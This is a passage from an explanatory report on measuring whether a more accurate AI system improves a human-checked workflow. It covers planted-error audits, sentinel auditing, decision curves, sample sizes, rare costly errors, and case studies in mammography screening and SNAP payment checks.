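The results were less encouraging in a simulation of breast cancer screening. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a third reads it if they disagree. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether it would be better to have only one first reader per image and use the time saved to show that reader extra images with planted tumours. Students stood in for radiologists and looked for blurred discs in noisy images. Only 4% of the ordinary images contained a target, but adding the planted images raised the share to 44%.

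With planted targets, the students probably found more of the real ones, but their false-alarm rate nearly tripled to about 20%. Their sensitivity (d′) showed no sign of being better than under double reading. Chen and Howe concluded that the method was not worth trying in a clinic. Their estimates are rough because each arrangement had only 13 or 14 first readers. The comparison was also with a second reader, so the results don't show that planting is useless for someone who works alone.

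The two studies probably differ because some targets are easier to recognise than others. A T is unmistakable once you look straight at it, so people who search better find more Ts without raising more false alarms. A blurred disc can still look like background noise, so people find more of them mainly by accepting weaker evidence. Chen and Howe's results fit this explanation, because they found weak evidence that planting did improve sensitivity when the targets were letters. In document review, comparing a figure with its source is more like looking for a T, while judging whether a paragraph is misleading is more like looking for a blurred disc.

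More false alarms can be acceptable if reviewers also catch more errors. In Gan and Gan's simulation of an organisation whose automated checker breaks down, reviewers detected 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5% when false alarms were allowed to rise from 5% to 20%, although their skill had not improved. A false alarm in document review may take a few minutes to resolve, whereas one in cancer screening sends a healthy woman for more tests.

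### Changing the feedback and the question

Epping and colleagues ran their field experiment on a platform where people compete to label medical images. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. Two-thirds of the images were ordinary work, and 20% of those showed cancerous cells. The other third were planted images with known answers. Participants got feedback only on the planted images, and their scores on those images decided who won small cash prizes.

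For some participants, 20% of the planted images showed cancerous cells, as in the ordinary work, and for the others 50% did. The 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary images but raised more false alarms. The prizes may explain part of the difference. Participants couldn't tell in advance which images counted towards their score, and when half of the scored images were cancerous, answering "cancerous" more often was a good way to win.

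The researchers also asked some participants for the probability that a cell was cancerous instead of a yes or no. Individuals missed about as many cancerous cells either way, but when 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, combining nine people's answers worked much better with probabilities. Suppose five people put the probability at 40% and four put it at 80%. A majority vote would classify the cell as healthy, but the average probability is 58%, so averaging would classify it as cancerous.

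Even the averages were too low for many cancerous cells, so Epping and colleagues used the planted images to correct them. If x is the group's average probability for an image, the corrected probability f satisfies

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α × ln(x/(1 − x)) + β

They chose the α and β that made the corrected probabilities best fit the known answers. If both were 1, for example, an average of 40% would become 64%.

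When 20% of the cells in the feedback images were cancerous, nine people voting yes or no missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Using corrected probabilities instead lowered the miss rate to about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of only about 3%. The improvement depended on the group correction. When the researchers only corrected each person's answers separately, individuals' miss rate rose to almost 60%, possibly because each person had judged too few planted images for a reliable correction.

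A balanced set of planted images is good for feedback but does not measure well how people perform in ordinary work, where cancerous cells are rarer. Epping and colleagues therefore recommend a separate set for measurement, with a realistic share of positive cases. They tested only one task and two mixtures, so the best mixture for other work is unknown.

### Paying people to find planted errors

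Paying workers for correct output becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Yin and colleagues' solution is *sentinel auditing*, in which the firm deliberately makes the AI's output wrong with probability ρ and pays the worker a bonus b for correcting it. Workers get no bonus for correcting natural errors, but they can't tell the two kinds apart without checking.

If c(e) is again the cost of effort e, q(e) the chance that it corrects an error, and μ(b) the value of the bonus to the worker, the worker's best effort e* satisfies

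ρ × μ(b) × q′(e*) = c′(e*)

The AI's error rate p does not appear in this equation. In the earlier example, where q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, it becomes

e* = ρ × μ(b)

For a worker who is indifferent to risk, μ(b) is b. If the firm plants errors in 5% of documents and pays 10 for each planted error the worker corrects, the worker catches half of all errors, both planted and natural. The expected bonus is 0.25 per document whether the AI gets 10% or 0.1% of documents wrong, far less than a reward for each correct output would cost. Since the catch rate stays at 50%, escaped errors fall in proportion to the AI's errors.

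The firm could instead plant errors in 1% of documents and pay 50 for each one caught. This takes less of the reviewers' time and would have the same effect on a worker who is indifferent to risk. A worker who dislikes risk would value the rare, large bonus less and put in less effort.

The scheme fails if workers can recognise planted errors without effort, because they will then check nothing else. If they can only guess, it still works, but less well. Yin and colleagues consider workers whose clues lead them to think an ordinary document is 20% less likely to contain a planted error. In the example, those workers would catch 40% of natural errors instead of 50%. A planted error can be easy to correct as long as finding it requires checking. In proofreading, for instance, most of the work is reading closely enough to notice a mistake.

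Yin and colleagues' experiments used simulated workers, not people. These workers responded to the bonus as the model predicts or, in one test, only 25% to 75% as strongly. The model also assumes that workers never change a correct output into a wrong one. A real firm would therefore have to count false alarms too and, like Yin and colleagues, pay only for the right correction.

### Reviewer time and errors left in the output

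Measuring the catch rate takes little time, since a few hundred planted errors give a useful estimate. Making errors seem more common takes more time. If a system gets 1% of documents wrong, the firm would have to plant errors in about 4% of documents to restore the 5% error rate that reviewers saw before an upgrade. It isn't clear that 5% would be enough to help, since planting raised the share of cases with a target to as much as 25% in Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 30% in Epping and colleagues' and 44% in Chen and Howe's.

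Planting errors in real documents also creates a risk that some will reach clients. Suppose the firm plants errors in 4,000 of its 100,000 documents and reviewers catch 40% of them. They miss 2,400 planted errors and about 600 natural ones. If nobody removed the missed planted errors, clients would receive about five times as many wrong documents as before. Even if the firm's software removed 99% of those planted errors, 24 would still reach clients.

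The firm can reduce this risk by saving each original document before it plants an error and releasing only the original. Someone still has to check that original, because a reviewer who finds the planted error may assume there are no others. Airport screeners have to inspect the bag again for this reason. Planting errors in copies of old documents that nobody will send out is safer, although an old date or a familiar client name could reveal the test. Like airport screeners, reviewers can know that errors are planted, as long as they can't tell which documents contain them.

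The firm also has to record planted errors separately from real ones. Otherwise it will overestimate the system's error rate, and developers may spend time fixing mistakes the system never made.

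## How to judge whether an accuracy gain improves a workflow

To decide whether to buy a more accurate system, a firm needs to know how often each system makes harmful errors, how many of those errors its reviewers catch, what the errors cost, and how much time people spend on checks and false alarms. It can then compare the expected cost of the whole workflow under each system and see how wrong its estimates would have to be to change the answer. Some months after adopting a new system, it has to measure again, because people work differently once they are used to it.

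### Deciding what to count

The unit of work should be whatever people will rely on, such as a finished contract. Suppose a system gets 99% of clauses right and each contract has 40 clauses. If the errors fall at random, about a third of the contracts will contain at least one.

Lijo defines a defect as anything the task's owner would send back, and recommends that auditors look for defects in the final output, after any human check, without knowing which workflow produced it. The answer key can also be wrong. In Ahuja's tests of document workflows, two models lost marks for correct answers because of an error in one key, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake. Ahuja found the error only by investigating an implausible result.

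The firm should sort errors by type, because a rare error may cost more and be harder to notice than a common one. The expected loss per output is the sum, over all types, of the rate of undetected errors times the cost of one such error. Results for each task matter for the same reason. One of Ahuja's models was right 92.7% of the time across all six workflows but only 31.9% when it had to reconcile account balances.

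Demonstrations are a poor guide to how often errors occur in real work. Of the 72 combinations of model, tool and workflow that Ahuja tested, 57 could pass a demonstration, which required one fully correct run on one case. Only 32 met a stricter standard that included 99% accuracy across all cases and repeated runs.

A random sample of real work gives the right base rate but may contain very few errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 items: 950 routine, 30 borderline and 20 defective. A representative sample of 100 contains two defects, so a checker that misses one appears to catch only half. A firm could instead test 40 items of each kind, drawing the defects from past audits, but would then have to weight the results to match the real mix.

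Suppose a checker flags 2 of the 40 routine items in the test, 8 of the 40 borderline ones (all of them acceptable) and 30 of the 40 defects. Three-quarters of its flags are correct. At the same rates, it would flag about 48 routine items, 6 borderline ones and 15 defects among the 1,000 real items, so only 22% of its flags would be correct.

### Two systems and 100,000 cases

The next example compares two systems that screen cases, such as insurance claims, for a problem that affects 1% of them. People review only the cases that a system flags. Each review costs $20, and each bad case that gets through costs $5,000.

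| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases flagged, out of 1,000 | 900 | 600 |
| Good cases flagged, out of 99,000 | 4,950 | 990 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Share of flags that are real | 15% | 38% |
| Cost of reviews | $117,000 | $31,800 |
| Cost of missed cases | $500,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Total | $617,000 | $2,031,800 |

System B is more accurate but costs more than three times as much. Accuracy depends mostly on how a system handles good cases, because nearly all the cases are good, but most of the cost comes from the bad ones. A program that cleared every case without checking any would be 99% accurate, better than either system, and would cost the firm $5 million. If reviewers recognised every bad case, reviewing all 100,000 cases would cost $2 million, slightly less than using B.

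*Bayes' rule* gives the share of flags that are real. If π is the base rate, s the share of bad cases that a system flags and f the share of good cases it flags, then

share of flags that are real = s × π / (s × π + f × (1 − π))

About 15% of A's flags are real problems (0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495)), so its reviewers see between five and six false alarms for every real problem, while B's reviewers see fewer than two. People take flags less seriously when most of them are false, so the calculation should use the number of bad cases that reviewers confirm instead of the number flagged.

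Suppose reviewers wrongly dismiss 30% of A's true flags but 5% of B's. With A, 370 bad cases get through and the total cost is about $1.97 million. With B, 430 get through and the total is about $2.18 million. A still costs less, but its advantage has shrunk from $1.4 million to about $0.2 million.

An advantage that small may disappear if the firm's estimates are wrong. B becomes cheaper if A's reviewers dismiss more than about 35% of its true flags, if a missed case costs less than $1,420, or if fewer than 0.27% of cases are bad. The firm should also test changes to several estimates at once, because halving either the base rate or the cost of a miss leaves A cheaper, but halving both makes B cheaper.

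### Net benefit and decision curves

Doctors face the same problem when choosing between diagnostic tests, and they often disagree about how much worse a missed disease is than an unnecessary procedure. Vickers and Elkin addressed this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Their method starts from the *threshold probability*, t, the lowest probability of disease at which a patient or doctor would act.

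The threshold reflects how people weigh the two kinds of error. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold is therefore 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

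*Net benefit* uses those odds to subtract false alarms from real finds:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP is the number of bad cases flagged, FP is the number of good cases flagged, and n is the total number of cases. In the screening example, a $20 review is worth doing if it has more than a 0.4% chance of preventing a $5,000 loss. This threshold equals odds of 1 to 249, so the firm should weigh 249 false alarms the same as one bad case found.

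System A's net benefit is then 0.0088, which is equivalent to finding 880 bad cases in 100,000 with no false alarms. The equivalent figure is 596 for System B and 602 for reviewing everything. Reviewing nothing always scores zero. Net benefit ranks the options in the same order as total cost because it is the money saved compared with reviewing nothing, divided by what each find is worth.

A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold, so people who value errors differently can each find the best choice for them. For the screening example, the results come down to four ranges:

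| Cost of a missed case | Threshold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $53 | Above 38% | Review nothing |
| $53 to $284 | 7% to 38% | System B |
| $284 to about $18,800 | 0.1% to 7% | System A |
| More than about $18,800 | Below 0.1% | Review everything |

A firm that can't price a missed case exactly can still choose A if it is sure the cost is between $1,000 and $10,000. These ranges assume that reviewers recognise every bad case they see. If they don't, reviewing everything is less attractive than it appears in the table, because reviewers would be looking for something that affects only 1% of cases.

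Accuracy can fall when a system's predictions improve. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues tested a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant (*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, 2024). At a threshold of 10%, the model was right about 79% of 894 women. When the researchers adjusted its probabilities to match the outcomes better, it detected a larger share of the malignant tumours, but its accuracy at that threshold fell. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad, while a 10% threshold implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad.

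Another common score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. It depends only on the ranking. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and might refuse a biopsy.

### How many cases a comparison needs

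The closer two systems are, the more cases it takes to tell them apart. If each system handles its own random sample, the number of cases needed per system is roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false positive if there is none. To tell 99.0% accuracy from 99.5%, a firm needs about 4,700 cases per system.

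Jarmak recommends running both systems on the same cases and comparing their results item by item, which usually takes fewer cases. If the better system avoids half of the other's errors and makes no new ones, about 1,600 cases are enough.

Comparing how many errors escape takes far more cases than detecting a large change in the error rate or the catch rate. In the document example, 500 errors in 100,000 documents escaped under the old system and 600 under the new one. To detect that difference directly, auditors would need to check about 86,000 reviewed documents from each system. A sample of 300 documents per system would probably show that the error rate had fallen from 5% to 1%, and a few dozen planted errors would show that the catch rate had dropped from 90% to 40%. These smaller samples couldn't establish whether slightly more or slightly fewer errors escape under the new system.

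Finding no errors in a sample is weaker evidence of a low error rate than it seems. If a system's error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. A system with a 1% error rate therefore has about a 5% chance of making no errors in 300 documents, so a firm that gets this result can't rule out that rate.

A firm can use the same rule to work out how many documents to audit before it stops checking. If checking is worthwhile only when more than 0.2% of documents are wrong, the firm needs to audit about 1,500 without finding an error. Lijo applied the rule to an experiment in which one AI model drafted financial briefs. An audit of 140 briefs found no errors, so the error rate was below 2.1% with 95% confidence. Checking was worthwhile only if the rate was above 4.5%, so the firm in the scenario could have skipped the checks.

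### Errors that are rare and very costly

No affordable sample will show how often the rarest errors occur. Suppose one document in a million contains an error that costs $5 million, and a new system raises the rate to three in a million. A firm that drafts 100,000 documents a year would then expect to lose $1.5 million a year to this error instead of $500,000. But a test on 10,000 documents would have only a 1% chance of including such an error with the old system and a 3% chance with the new one, so nearly every test would miss what may be the largest cost. To show that the rate was below one in a million, the firm would need 3 million documents without such an error, or 30 years of work.

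Even a firm that knew the rate shouldn't rely on the average loss alone. One $5 million loss every ten years costs the same on average as a thousand $500 errors every year, but the single large loss could bankrupt the firm. In other fields the loss is a death, and the people at risk may not accept that savings elsewhere make up for it.

The firm should therefore set a separate limit for such errors and reject any system that exceeds it, however much money the system would save. Gan and Gan distinguish this kind of requirement from minimising expected cost. In their simulation, they required an organisation to detect at least half of all errors whenever its automated checker was unavailable. The requirement did not raise costs with the two less informative checkers, but it raised them by about 15% with the most informative one, because without it the organisation would have let its reviewers'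 skill fade.

Because a firm can't measure the rate of these errors directly, it has to test the safeguards against them. It can plant examples of each known type. Where possible, it can also have a program check every document for that type, so that detection doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention. These measures help only with errors that somebody has thought of, so the firm may also want to limit how much work it gives a new system at first.

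### Comparing whole workflows

A trial should compare the old system and its check with the new system and its check, from the moment work arrives until somebody uses the result. It is also worth testing the new system alone, to see whether the check still adds anything, and people alone, to see whether the firm needs a system at all. Few of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled tested the AI alone.

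Many claims about speed also leave out part of the workflow. OpenAI announced that its models could complete the office tasks in its GDPval benchmark about 100 times faster than experts. According to Lijo, an expert takes 404 minutes on an average GDPval task, while GPT-5 drafts an answer in about 4.5 minutes and an expert needs 109 minutes to review it. Even if every draft were perfect, reviewing them all would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times.

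Time and errors have to be measured in the same trial. Lijo reanalysed an experiment in which consultants did a task chosen because AI was bad at it. Of those working without AI, 84.5% were right, and they took 37.7 minutes on average. Of those using GPT-4, 70.6% were right, and they took 30.9 minutes. Using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer later took less than about 49 minutes.

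Researchers should time people instead of asking them how long they took. In a study by METR, an AI evaluation group, developers misjudged the effect of AI on their speed by about 40 percentage points. The analysis must also account for differences between reviewers, because 1,000 documents checked by ten people provide less information than 1,000 documents each checked by a different person. In Lijo's simulation of a trial with 16 workers, 95% confidence intervals that treated every task as independent contained the true answer only 88% of the time.

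*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a trial of a whole breast cancer screening workflow. The Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

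The researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. This count includes errors that nobody noticed at the time. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay (2026). According to ecancer, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear in each group, and an earlier analysis found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

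The 12% drop in interval cancers with AI could easily be chance, since the rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other. The trial was designed to test whether screening with AI was no worse than screening without it, and AI screening met that standard with much less work. The trial didn't test the AI without radiologists, so it can't show how much their check contributed.

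### Costing a check on food benefits

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses a simulation to show that workflow accounting can also help before anyone runs a trial. SNAP is the US programme that helps poor households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors amount to 6% or more of benefits will have to pay part of the cost of those benefits. States can reduce errors by having experienced staff check cases before paying benefits, but they don't have enough staff to check every case.

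The simulation uses government records of real payment errors to compare three ways of directing these checks. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by their risk of containing an error, and staff search the riskiest ones. In the second, an AI reads each case file and flags specific discrepancies. The third combines the two methods. Staff check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases without flags.

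Chohlas-Wood assumes that searching one part of a case, such as earned income, takes 10 minutes and corrects the errors there half the time. Checking a flag takes 5 minutes, and staff correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags. The AI flags 80% of the errors it could in principle detect, and 80% of its flags point to real errors. It can't detect an error that leaves no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

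Of the 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) that start at 6% or above, the combined method brings 26 below 6%, the risk model alone brings 25, and the AI flags alone bring 19. In jurisdictions where both the combined method and the risk model alone get below 6%, the risk model alone typically costs about seven times as much.

A more accurate risk model wouldn't close the gap with the combined method. Raising its AUC from 0.77 to 0.95 would still leave it costing at least four times as much, and even a model that perfectly identified the cases with errors would cost three times as much. Knowing where in a case to look helps staff more than knowing which case to look at, because it lowers the cost of each success. Staff time costs a state $30 an hour, so searching the right part of a case costs $5 and works half the time, or $10 per success. Checking a flag costs $2.50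 and leads to a correction 64% of the time, or about $3.90 per success.

How large the saving is depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Cost of the risk model alone, as a multiple of the combined method |
|---|---|
| None | About 7 |
| Searching one part of a case takes 20 minutes | 14.0 |
| Searching one part of a case takes 5 minutes | 3.5 |
| Checking a flag takes 10 minutes | 4.2 |
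| A search succeeds 80% of the time | 2.8 |

The simulation may overestimate search time. It allows 20 minutes to check both earned and unearned income, but Chohlas-Wood cites a state where experienced staff did this in under 5 minutes. If searches were that fast and worked just as well, the combined method might cost more than half as much as the risk model alone.

No AI read real case files for this study, so the AI's success rates are guesses. The costs leave out building the system, correcting the errors and any delay for applicants. The study also assumes that reviewers' success rates stay the same however many false flags they see. If reviewers succeed with 60% of real flags instead of 80%, the combined method brings 24 jurisdictions below 6% instead of 26. A state could time a few hundred real searches and flag checks before spending money on either method.

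### Measuring again after people adapt

A forecast can fail because people respond to the change. Agarwal and colleagues cite an attempt at the US Air Force Academy to raise performance by using earlier data to choose which cadets to put together in a squadron. It failed because the designers hadn't anticipated how cadets would form their own groups.

Reviewers who are new to a system may check slowly because they are still learning it, and carefully because they don't yet trust it. A trial in the first few weeks could therefore overstate both how long checking takes and the share of errors it catches. The firm should repeat its measurements after a few months, using the same kinds of planted error, and again whenever the supplier changes the system. It should also record how much work the system now handles, and what kind.

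If the catch rate has fallen, the firm can change the check, but it has to test the new version too, because people may like a change that doesn't help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a new screen for checking AI agents' work, which showed what each task required and what the agent had assumed. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

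Telling reviewers how their decisions turned out may help more. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI. When people saw the AI's explanations and learned whether their own answers were right, they and the AI together tended to do better than either alone. When they saw explanations without that feedback, the combination tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. The studies being compared also differed in other ways, so feedback may not be the cause.

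### Choosing what to do

Once it has these measurements, the firm can compare its options directly. In the document example, review costs $200,000 and 500 errors escape with the old system, against $50,000 and 600 errors with the new one, or 1,000 errors if nobody checks. Suppose the firm also tests a redesigned check for the new system, which costs $150,000 and lets 250 errors escape. The best choice then depends on what an escaped error costs:

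| Cost of an escaped error | Old system, current check | New system, current check | New system, redesigned check | New system, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $220,000 | $74,000 | $160,000 | $40,000 |
| $200 | $300,000 | $170,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $2,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,250,000 | $650,000 | $2,000,000 |

At $40 per error, the firm should buy the new system and stop checking. At $200, it should buy the system and keep the current check. At $2,000, it should buy the system only if it can also introduce the redesigned check, because otherwise the old system is cheaper. These totals should include clients' losses, or the firm may choose the first row when the last one applies.

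| Decision | When to choose it |
|---|---|
| Keep the check | The new system with the current check costs less than the old workflow, the new system alone and any redesigned check the firm has tested. |
| Redesign the check | A different check, such as one that covers only doubtful cases or compares figures with their sources, has the lowest total cost in a trial. |
| Drop the check | The new system alone costs least, and enough audited cases show that its error rate is below the level at which checking pays. The firm should still audit a random sample. |
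| Decline the upgrade | The old workflow costs less than every tested version of the new one, or the new system exceeds the firm's limit for rare and very costly errors. |
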